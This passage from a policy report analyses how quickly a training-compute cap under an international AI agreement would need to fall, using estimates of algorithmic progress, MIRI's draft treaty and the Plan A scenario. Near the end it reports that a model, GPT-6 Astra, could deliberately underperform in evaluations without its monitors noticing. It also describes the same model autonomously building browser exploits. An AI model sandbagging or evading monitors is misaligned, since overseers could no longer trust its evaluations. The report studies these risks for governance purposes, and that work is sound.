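Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the data explanation in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years (own arithmetic), much less than the 44-fold product of the two separate figures.

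That is the lowest recent estimate, and it comes from controlled experiments, so it deserves some weight. But it leaves out synthetic data, paid expert data and reinforcement learning, and Patel and Han tested the models on fairly easy questions. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, because mediocre text does little harm to a large model. Their most important point for a cap is that most of the text collections they compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, which filtering can improve only so far. They didn't test whether synthetic data removes that limit.

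The estimates also account poorly for post-training, because developers publish so little about it. Ho estimates a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of that gain is compute shifted from training to use, since these models need less training to reach a given score but more compute for each answer. Scher counts the whole gain as progress because using a model is usually cheap compared with what a determined attacker could spend. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about \$24 each. A cap on training compute would not count the extra compute used to answer.

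Recent tests make older models look worse than they were. Hardly any developers trained models for multi-step work with software tools in 2023, but indexes now weight such work heavily, so a trend line from 2023 to 2025 partly reflects changes in what developers trained for. Ho lowers his estimate only slightly for this because he thinks models carry much of what they learn over to other tasks.

The most serious statistical objection comes from Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 model treats software quality as a function of the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. But laboratories differ, the public data don't show by how much, and a laboratory's methods influence how much compute it chooses to use. If the laboratories with the best methods run the largest training runs, the model will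 attribute gains from software to compute and underestimate software progress. If laboratories with weak methods use a lot of compute to make up for them, the model will overestimate software progress. Ho, whose paper Whitfill criticizes, calls the objection potentially devastating and says that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found.

### Easy scores and hard scores

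All these methods summarise progress in a single number, but the rate depends on the capability level chosen. The clearest demonstration is from image recognition, where *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) measured how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy on a standard set of photographs had halved. The halving time was 7.72 months at 60% accuracy, 6.71 months at 80%, and 0.67 months at 88%, which was close to the best result then known. At these rates, the compute needed falls about threefold a year at 60% accuracy and about 250,000-fold a year at 88% (own arithmetic).

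Epoch AI explains the pattern in its summary of the work. An old method can reach an easy score with more compute, so newer methods save only a moderate amount. The old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, so nearly all the improvement looks like better software. Epoch AI concludes that the choice between an easy and a hard threshold can change the measured pace by about a factor of ten.

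Scher's lines for language models vary as much but without a clear pattern. The compute required for a score of 20 fell about ninefold a year, compared with 210-fold for 25, 17-fold for 30, close to 30,000-fold for 45 and about twofold for 50. Small samples probably explain the extremes, since the line at 50 is based on only two models. The lines for scores from 30 to 40 have more data and agree reasonably well, at 17-fold to 26-fold a year.

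It is therefore doubtful that required compute falls by the same factor at every capability level, so delegates who choose which level to freeze are also partly choosing how fast the cap must fall. If the language models behave like the image classifiers, a cap meant to hold capability well below the frontier would need to fall more slowly than one meant to hold it at the frontier.

### Gains that appear only at scale

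Many improvements in software are worth more in a large run than in a small one. Researchers call them scale-dependent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied the most important case, the move from the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, to the Transformer, on which nearly all current ones are built. They trained both designs at a range of small sizes and fitted a curve to each. With $F$ as the training compute, the loss above its floor was

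$$86.2\,F^{-0.093} \ \text{for the Transformer and} \ 39.7\,F^{-0.067} \ \text{for the LSTM.}$$

The Transformer's curve falls more steeply, so its advantage grows with compute. The advantage rises roughly with the 0.39th power of the Transformer's compute, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase (own arithmetic, from setting the two expressions equal). Ho's post quotes a saving of 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The current version reports 7.9-fold and 29-fold at two levels of loss. It also extrapolates to training runs of about $10^{22}$ FLOP, the scale of 2023, and estimates a combined effect of 3,360-fold from all the software changes it considers.

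A second scale-dependent change corrected the published advice on dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which until 2022 favoured the model too much. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. The other changes since 2017 that they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total, and by about the same factor at every size.

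*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, describes a thought experiment in which everyone switched to the Transformer in 2018, nobody improved the software afterwards, and training runs kept growing. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM would widen every year, and the statistical method would record steady software progress even though the software had not changed. Training runs did keep growing over those years, so some of the progress in the older estimates may be a by-product of that growth, which a cap would end.

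*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two formulas that show what is at stake. Let $C$ be capability, $A$ the quality of the software and $T$ the training compute of a run. The usual assumption is $C = A \cdot T$, so better software raises capability without limit even when $T$ is fixed. The extreme alternative is

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

in which software helps only as long as there is enough compute to exploit it. If $T$ stays at 100 units, capability rises until $A$ reaches 100 and then stops at 10,000, however clever the researchers are. The paper treats this as an extreme case and not as a description of the world. If reality lay even partly in that direction, though, a fixed cap would slow progress far more than an efficiency factor estimated in the years of growth suggests.

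A falling cap would also push training towards scales where such improvements save less compute. Suppose a new method's advantage over the Transformer grows with scale in the same way as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and that the method cuts the compute needed tenfold in a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. In a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the saving would be only about 1.7-fold (own arithmetic). The compute needed for a modest capability would then fall much more slowly than that for a frontier one.

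The evidence from small runs does show slower progress. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold a year comes from runs of $10^{19}$ FLOP or less. The February essay also considers Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project, which matches GPT-2 for \$73. OpenAI had spent about \$43,000 seven years earlier. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better use of the chips 2.5, better learning algorithms 5 and better data 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year (own arithmetic).

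Many small runs might not replace large ones in the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that helps only in large runs can look unremarkable in small ones, so researchers limited to small runs may never notice it. Past algorithms have tended to give larger gains as compute grew, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would not work.

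There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this result when setting a cap. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, holding the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, their estimate of the total gain, 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes they found date from before 2023, and developers working under a cap would already have adopted them. The experiments do not cover reinforcement learning or the newest data.

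Scher's estimates also include progress at the scale that a cap would affect. The two Qwen models straddle $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the compute saving between them was large. Stronger models may have contributed to that saving, but the public record doesn't show by how much. Ho hopes that someone will repeat the scaling experiments with larger runs. A treaty body could do this at the cap by training the same size of model each year with the previous year's methods and the current ones, and measuring how much compute the new methods save. However, it could measure only the methods that developers were willing to share.

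## How fast must the cap fall to hold the best AI at a fixed capability?

Constant capability is the easiest of the three goals to turn into a formula. The permitted level never changes, so the general rule reduces to

$$T(t) = \frac{T(0)}{a^t}.$$

$T(0)$ is the training compute that the frozen level needs on the day the agreement starts, and $a$ is the efficiency factor.

The halving time gives a better feel for the pace. The cap has halved after $h$ months if $a^{h/12} = 2$, so

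$$h = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln a}.$$

To hold capability fixed, the cap must halve every 7.6 months if $a$ is 3, the rate for language models up to 2023. It must halve every 3.6 months if $a$ is 10, Ho's best guess in 2026, and every 2.0 months if $a$ is 60, the higher of Scher's two averages. The table applies these rates to a cap that starts at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the outside estimate for Grok 4. The halving times and the table's results are this report's own calculations.

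| Efficiency factor | Halving time | Cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 3.6 months | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 60 | 2.0 months | $8 \times 10^{24}$ | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |

After one year the highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of 20, and after five years by a factor of about three million. That range is too wide for negotiators to sensibly write a five-year schedule into a treaty. They would do better to agree on a method and let reviewers calculate the cap at each review.

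The reviewers also have to allow for progress between reviews. Suppose they meet once a year, as in Miotti's draft, and set the cap at exactly the compute needed to reach the frozen level that day. Just before the next meeting, methods will have improved by a factor of $a$, and a run at the cap will produce a model well above the frozen level. To prevent this, they would have to set the cap at the compute they expect to be enough to reach the frozen level at the next meeting. With $a$ at 60, the cap would then start each year 60 times lower than necessary. Monthly adjustments would shrink that factor to 1.4 (own arithmetic), but they require measurements fine enough to detect a month's progress, and the margin of error on the best capability index equals about two and a half months of progress.

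### How long a fixed cap would hold

The cap in MIRI's draft, $10^{24}$ FLOP, is far below what frontier models use, so new models trained under it could not match the best old ones straight away. How long that lasts depends on the headroom, the factor by which the compute required for a level exceeds what a run may use. If Grok 4's level required $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the headroom was 500. Software progress uses it up when $a^t$ equals the headroom, which happens after

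$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{headroom})}{\ln a} \text{ years.}$$

A cap that stayed at $10^{24}$ FLOP would therefore keep new models below that level for 5.7 years if $a$ is 3, 2.7 years if it is 10 and 1.5 years if it is 60 (own arithmetic). If $a$ is 1.57, which is Patel and Han's estimate and the lowest recent one, the cap would keep them below it for almost 14 years.

How long a cap lasts depends on the logarithm of the headroom, so mistakes about the starting point matter less than mistakes about the rate of progress. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, so the true headroom may have been only 100-fold. The three periods would then shrink to 4.2, 2.0 and 1.1 years. Misjudging the rate has a larger effect, since a cap that lasts 5.7 years at threefold progress a year lasts less than half as long at tenfold.

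Some of this time would pass before the agreement took effect. MIRI roughly imagines its agreement starting one to two years after it published the draft, and it expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall a good deal in the meantime. Two years of negotiation would leave 3.7 of the 5.7 years at the slow rate and about eight months at the middle one. At 60-fold a year, developers could train a model as good as Grok 4 within the cap before the treaty took effect. But the frontier would advance during the talks, so a freeze at the capability level of the starting day would probably leave more time than this.

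Parties who want to hold the best model in existence constant could take advantage of the headroom. They could leave the cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP until the frozen level needs no more than that, and begin lowering it only then:

$$T(t) = \min\left(10^{24},\ \frac{F(K,0)}{a^t}\right).$$

In the middle case that gives them almost three years to measure $a$ before they have to act on it.

MIRI's draft agreement would also try to stop the required compute from falling. Inspectors would monitor training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and developers could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If these rules worked perfectly, $a$ would be 1 for monitored runs and the cap would never have to fall. But inspectors would have to recognise new methods, which would be especially hard for improvements in data, the apparent source of much recent progress. MIRI describes its thresholds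 as a gamble that $10^{24}$ FLOP with old methods, or $10^{22}$ with illicit new ones, is not enough to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

### What happens to existing models

Existing models would stay in use under MIRI's draft, which Barnett thinks would make restraint easier economically and politically. The world therefore keeps its best model, and a freeze only has to stop anyone from training a better one. Other developers may catch up with the current best.

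The formula guarantees that they can, because it sets the cap at exactly the compute needed to match the frozen level. Catching up also becomes cheaper every year. MIRI estimates that a $10^{24}$ FLOP run costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP run would cost about \$500 million. With $a$ at 10, an equally good model would cost \$50 million a year later and \$500,000 after three years, even if chips got no cheaper (own arithmetic). Constant capability does not mean constant risk, partly because many more people could afford to train a model as capable as the best one.

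The estimate of $a$ the parties should use depends on which capability level they freeze. Scher's fast rates partly reflect distillation, which lets a small training run match its teacher model but not surpass it. If the parties freeze capability at the level of the best existing model, copying that model is allowed, and the cap only has to offset the slower progress that lets developers surpass it. If they freeze it at the level of the best model trainable under the cap, the faster rate fits, because copies of stronger old models could exceed that level.

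The formula assumes that every run starts from scratch, but MIRI's draft also allows further training of old models. A developer could add the permitted $10^{23}$ FLOP to the best existing model, whose original training run may have been thousands of times larger. Lowering the cap on new runs would not prevent this. Parties who wanted a strict freeze would have to forbid general training of the strongest models, or test them after each update and withdraw any version that had gained too much capability.

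### When the cap becomes too small to enforce

The formula can give an arbitrarily low cap, but inspectors can only enforce a cap on runs they can find. MIRI's draft requires monitoring for clusters larger than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. MIRI calculates that 16 of these chips would need 730 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. They would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week and $5 \times 10^{23}$ in a year (own arithmetic). These times are somewhat too short because they assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed, which real training runs do not achieve.

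By MIRI's figures, matching Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would take about 16,000 H100s a year. With $a$ at 10, training an equally good model over a year would need 1,600 chips one year later, then 160, then 16. An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the frozen level after three years and exceed it soon afterwards. Reaching it would take 6.3 years if $a$ were 3 and 1.7 years if $a$ were 60 (own arithmetic). In the most extreme case in the table, the cap after five years is $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about eleven minutes.

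A cap that starts at $10^{24}$ FLOP has much less room to fall, because it is only one halving above what 16 chips can do in a year. If the parties began cutting it immediately to hold the best trainable model constant, a patient cheater with a small cluster could break the freeze within 7.6 months even at the slow rate. MIRI concedes that a 16-chip cluster is probably too small for inspectors to monitor reliably. It also wants thresholds high enough that nobody breaks the rules by accident, and it chose $10^{22}$ FLOP as the start of monitoring partly to exclude hobbyists. A ban that fell below $10^{22}$ FLOP would cover them.

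Barnett warns that if software keeps improving, developers will eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. He writes that limits on computation would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics card was enough. The same problem applies to a freeze on capability. To delay this, he suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitor smaller clusters, and that internet providers could look for the traffic of a training run spread over many sites. Each of these measures makes inspections more intrusive. Barnett concludes that any attempt to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research too.

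Those limits help a freeze more than any change the parties can make to the cap. If progress is threefold a year, a cap starting at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP takes almost ten years to reach $10^{22}$. If restrictions on research cut $a$ to 1.5, it would take about 27 years (own arithmetic).

### Freezing today's level or a later one

The formula works for any level of capability, so the parties still have to choose one. A freeze at today's level would suit those who fear for jobs, but it would only limit job losses, because employers could still make more use of the models they already have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that AI frozen at its present abilities would still transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did, according to the summary of his interview in Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

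MIRI would stay below today's frontier as a precaution. It accepts that too low a limit would waste a huge amount of value, but it thinks existing models may be close to some dangerous abilities, particularly doing AI research without people.

The AI Futures Project would freeze capability much later. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do, and is not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to locate nearly all AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training better models under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it at "top-expert-dominating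 AI", meaning systems that can do what the best human experts do, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows in 2040, though the group would extend the pause if the safety problems remained unsolved.

In terms of the general rule, $K^*$ rises until about 2035 and then stays constant. The cap need not fall during the first phase and could well rise, because the authors want most of the improvement to come from larger training runs and as little as possible from better software. They argue that governments can guard chips but can't easily stop ideas from spreading. If that policy held $a$ to 1.5, the cap would have to fall by a factor of about eight over a five-year pause. If $a$ returned to 10 during the pause, the factor would be 100,000 (own arithmetic).

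Freezing later also helps with measurement. Nobody knows yet how many FLOP it would take to train an expert-level model. If the ceiling rises gradually, developers will have trained such a model just before the pause, and inspectors will have a record of how much compute it took.

### Why the authors would not freeze sooner

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, sets out the case against freezing early in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). His main worry is that the agreement would collapse before anyone had made use of the time. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The authors also expect inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. In a hypothetical world with the equivalent of ten million H100s, that would be 150,000 chips, enough to perform about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in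 a year, or nine times the cap at the top of the table (own arithmetic). The authors calculate that a hidden project on that 1.5% would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that people lose track, but a freeze lasting several decades would give it that time. Alexander adds that better chips and algorithms would eventually put dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory. The risk of pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters that AI might help prevent also accumulates during a freeze.

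The authors chose expert level because they think people can still control such systems. Guarded data centres, monitoring by other AIs and searches of everyone who leaves the building might contain a system as able as the best humans, but would not contain a superintelligence. The expert-level systems would then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people intend.

The authors think poorly of a crude compute cap because, in their view, the value of a slowdown depends on how much useful safety research people do during it. A long pause at a low level of capability might achieve less than a shorter one at a higher level, because safety methods developed for weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. A cap that makes no exception for safety research also slows the work that the pause is supposed to allow. One of the authors gives a ten-year slowdown enforced only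 by harsh compute caps a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 95% for a well-executed Plan A and 20% for no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the comparison favours Plan A because it sets an ideal version of that plan against a naive version of the alternative. Even so, he thinks a crude cap is far better than nothing.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

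### Objections to the plan

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the level is too high. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he calls the plan the best concrete picture of a good future he has seen but doubts it would work, because people researching alignment together with AIs would probably settle on wrong answers. He would prefer to stop developing more capable AI, which the paper calls Plan S, and hopes that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch. The paper describes Plan S as a serious proposal that might even be better, but says such a ban would probably be unstable and hard to sell. The choice between the plans therefore depends largely on how long governments would keep to an agreement that offered them no progress, and the arms-control record is too short to settle that.

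Others object that the plan would require companies to publish their methods. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that somebody could then discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware. In the formula, the required compute would drop suddenly, and no cap could follow it. He would make it a crime to pass on such knowledge. Defenders reply that the plan contains substantial measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that companies have less reason to look for new methods if competitors can copy them at once. One author adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe, though he would consider tighter rules if they had political support. A participant in the same discussion argues that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it in secret,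 and neither could check that the other was not doing the same.

Another commenter thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely, because he believes that about 90% of algorithmic progress pays off only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support this view. But computing power keeps growing under Plan A, so a breakthrough would do more damage there than in a world with few chips.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* develops that point into the most serious criticism of how the plan carries out its freeze. In the plan's scenario, software progress pauses around 2030 while the world's stock of AI computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without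 the plan if the agreement broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A government that broke the agreement could also use any published method that the agreement had banned.

A freeze that relies on a falling cap creates a similar overhang, because software gains build up unused. Suppose software improves tenfold a year for five years while the cap holds the best model at its original level. If the agreement then collapsed, a developer who returned to the original run size would have 100,000 times as much effective compute as the frozen model had (own arithmetic). Software progress might well be slower under a cap, but the gap would still widen every year the freeze held.

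Under the plan, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the deal failed. Forethought doubts that either side could detect a breach and act on it within days, or would want to. A side that destroyed the other's data centres would lose its own, and eventually the factories and robots that depended on them too.

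Forethought would instead start by freezing the amount of computing hardware and letting capability rise slowly through software. It admits that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and that some efficient designs are harder to supervise. One contributor to Plan A also favours a version that limits the supply of computing power and lets algorithms advance, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Forethought leans towards this order mainly because governments could reverse it. If slow progress through software proved unsafe, they could build more data centres, whereas governments that had built the data centres first would have to agree to tear them down.

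## How does the calculation change if the aim is to stay below a danger threshold?

Governments that fear one particular ability, and not progress as such, have no reason to freeze AI at whatever level it has reached. They want every model to stay below the danger threshold, $D$. With $D$ in place of the frozen level, the general rule becomes

$$T(t) = \frac{F(D,0)}{a^t}.$$

$F(D,0)$ is the training compute a developer would need to reach $D$ with the methods available when the agreement begins. The slope is the same as for a freeze, and only the starting level changes. The parties would stay below this line because nobody knows $D$ exactly.

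If $D$ is above today's frontier, the parties have time before they must lower the cap. Suppose reaching $D$ takes 100 times the effective compute of today's frontier, and the parties set the cap at the size of today's largest run. The cap can stay there until software progress has closed the gap. The table shows how long this takes for several gap sizes and values of the efficiency factor, $a$ (own arithmetic).

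| Compute needed for $D$, relative to today's frontier | $a = 3$ | $a = 10$ | $a = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 7 months |
| The same | Cap falls from the first day | Cap falls from the first day | Cap falls from the first day |
| One tenth | Cap drops tenfold at once | Cap drops tenfold at once | Cap drops tenfold at once |

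These periods assume that today's largest run used no more compute than it needed, which is doubtful. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute. If $D$ takes 100 times as much compute as GPT-5's run, a cap the size of Grok 4's run is only 20-fold below $D$ and can stay in place for 2.7, 1.3 or 0.7 years (own arithmetic).

If a run ten times smaller than today's largest could already reach $D$, the cap has to drop tenfold on the first day, from Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to $5 \times 10^{25}$, and keep falling after that.

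Mistakes are more serious under this target. If the cap is already close to $D$ and the parties lower it a few months late, somebody can train the model that the agreement exists to prevent. If the parties were holding capability constant, the same delay would let somebody train a slightly better model than they intended.

### The limits in MIRI's agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI aims to keep AI below a danger threshold. Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI superhuman enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so Article II adds a presumption that anyone who trains an AI above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. But the drafters want progress to stop earlier, before any system can automate AI research,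 so $D$ in the calculation is closer to automated research than to superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and limits further training of existing models to $10^{23}$ FLOP. The limit for existing models is lower because 50 to 100 of them had already exceeded $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and many are free to download. The drafters think nobody can stop people from using those models, but that governments can stop people from changing them much. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this view some support, since large gains from further training of open models have tended to take about ten times more training.

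The limit for existing models matters more the closer the frontier is to $D$, because $F(D,0)$ is the compute needed to reach $D$ from scratch, and a developer who starts with a model just below $D$ may need very little. On MIRI's figures, a cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest the agreement leaves unmonitored, could perform $10^{23}$ FLOP in 73 days (own arithmetic).

Before starting a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the developer must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. The inspectors would also learn how capable models from small runs have become, and therefore how fast methods are improving despite the bans and whether to lower the cap.

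The research restrictions cover better general training methods, ways of spreading a run over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. The drafters worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at threefold a year. A cap that follows a smooth curve would immediately be seven times too high after such a discovery. They also fear that researchers might develop a different approach to AI that needs much less computation, in which case a FLOP cap would not help at all.

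### Who may lower the cap

The Director-General of the agreement's technical body may change the limits at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto.

This works poorly for a cap that has to keep falling. If $a$ is 10, the cap must fall by about a sixth every month (own arithmetic), and either government could restore the old limit by doing nothing. The parties could instead approve the formula once, so that it applies unless both governments agree to depart from it.

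*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority decides. Majority voting would make it easier to lower the cap, but Washington and Beijing might not accept being outvoted on it. The later draft seems to give priority to their consent.

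### Arguing from ignorance

MIRI argues that the cap should be far below the frontier because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to build superintelligence or an automated researcher. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

This argument supports stopping but does not determine where, since not knowing where the cliff is would justify a cap of $10^{22}$ FLOP as well as one of $10^{24}$. In practice, the number comes from the record so far. Models trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and the methods of mid-2025 had done nothing catastrophic. The drafters then set the cap lower than that record alone would require, partly to allow for progress before the treaty took effect. They also point out that tests often miss what a model can do, and that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models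 could give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

One reader of the agreement objected that its limits are far too low. The reader calculated that 16 H100 chips, running at half their rated speed, would take almost 2,000 years to perform the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of the largest known runs, none of which had caused a catastrophe. Even if methods became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years, so the reader thought clusters of that size should be legal. MIRI's team replied that the chips can run about twice as fast using less precise numbers, and that most of the disagreement comes from measuring against $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP instead of $10^{24}$.

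The reader's estimate depends on methods improving only tenfold over the whole ban. Ho's best guess is that they now improve that much in one year. By the reader's figures, 64 chips perform about $10^{24}$ FLOP in a year. If $a$ is 10, a year-long run on those chips could match Grok 4 after 2.7 years (own arithmetic). The reader's estimate would hold only if the research restrictions worked very well.

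The other half of the objection is stronger. If the largest runs so far have been harmless, $D$ must lie above them, and a cap 500 times lower needs a separate justification. The delay before the treaty takes effect provides much of it. If progress is tenfold per year, the compute needed to reach Grok 4's level would fall in two years to $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, only five times the cap (own arithmetic). But if $a$ is 3, that level would still need more than 50 times the cap, and only the argument about fog would justify the difference.

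MIRI sets its cap below the frontier only as a precaution, so its reasoning would allow a much higher cap if researchers established that training an automated researcher takes $10^{28}$ FLOP with the permitted methods. A government that wants no further progress would keep the cap where it is even then. Until that evidence exists, both would support the same cap.

### Which danger?

The candidates for $D$ range from abilities that models may already have to ones that nobody can yet describe in detail. Barnett uses the broadest definition. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm itself or substantially help to develop a model that could. He also includes any model that somebody could modify to do either. On this definition the cap has to follow whichever dangerous ability is cheapest to reach:

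$$F(D,t) = \min_i F(D_i,t),$$

where each $D_i$ is one of the abilities in question. The cheapest ability can change over time, because progress may be faster for some abilities than for others.

Superintelligence is the most distant danger threshold and the worst to cross. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the misuse of weaker AI, but not a system able to take power from people permanently. Superintelligence is useless as a threshold for inspectors, because a test that confirmed it would come too late.

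Automated AI research comes earlier, and it would invalidate the formula, which assumes that $a$ does not depend on how capable the models are. A model that does research would speed up the search for better methods, so if a government allowed one, its cap would become obsolete sooner than planned. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the work. The ability also develops gradually, so it is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for automated research.

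Help with biological weapons is a nearer threshold. Anthropic divides it into two levels, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, and treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached only CB-1. The choice of $D$ also affects which exceptions to the cap make sense. MIRI's agreement lets the technical body approve runs above the cap for purposes such as medical technology. That exception is reasonable if the danger is superintelligence, but riskier if the danger is a model that can explain how to make a pathogen.

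Autonomous cyberattack is the candidate for which a developer has publicly declared a crossing at the highest level it defines.

### Thresholds that models have already crossed

OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On September 1, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had.

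The evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on one that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the questions had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it produced a web page that ran commands on the computer of anyone who opened it.

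OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February, about seven months before the Critical finding. It responded to that finding with safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, and it restarted its large frontier run on August 28, four days before it announced that a model had crossed the Critical threshold. It released the model on September 3, limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

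A developer uses a threshold of this kind to decide when to add protection, whereas a treaty's danger threshold is supposed to be a level that nobody reaches. If the parties adopted OpenAI's definition as $D$, they would already be in the bottom rows of the table, and the cap would have to fall at once. A government could reasonably refuse, arguing that Astra's attacks are serious but survivable and that software companies can repair the flaws it finds. That government would set $D$ higher, probably at automated research. The choice depends on how much harm the parties will accept from systems they think they can control, so measuring FLOP cannot settle it.

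A cap still helps after a model crosses the danger threshold, because it stops developers from going much further with larger runs and limits how many others can train an equally capable model. If training a model as capable as Astra took as much compute as training Grok 4, a cap fixed at $10^{24}$ FLOP would keep newcomers from reaching that level for 2.7 years, assuming the compute needed fell tenfold each year. Defenders could use that time to fix software.

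Lowering the cap does nothing about a model that has already crossed the threshold, since nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Barnett writes that governments would then have to control how people use the model, either by checking for forbidden work or by making sure that chips run only approved models. MIRI's agreement omits such controls because its drafters did not consider the models of 2025 dangerous enough to need them. Parties that signed it after they believed a model had crossed the threshold would need an extra rule, such as confining that model to monitored data centres. Even that would probably fail if the developer had already published the model's parameters.

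Testers may also miss that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors noticing, though only in tests that pushed the model to evade them.

### Estimating the compute a dangerous ability needs

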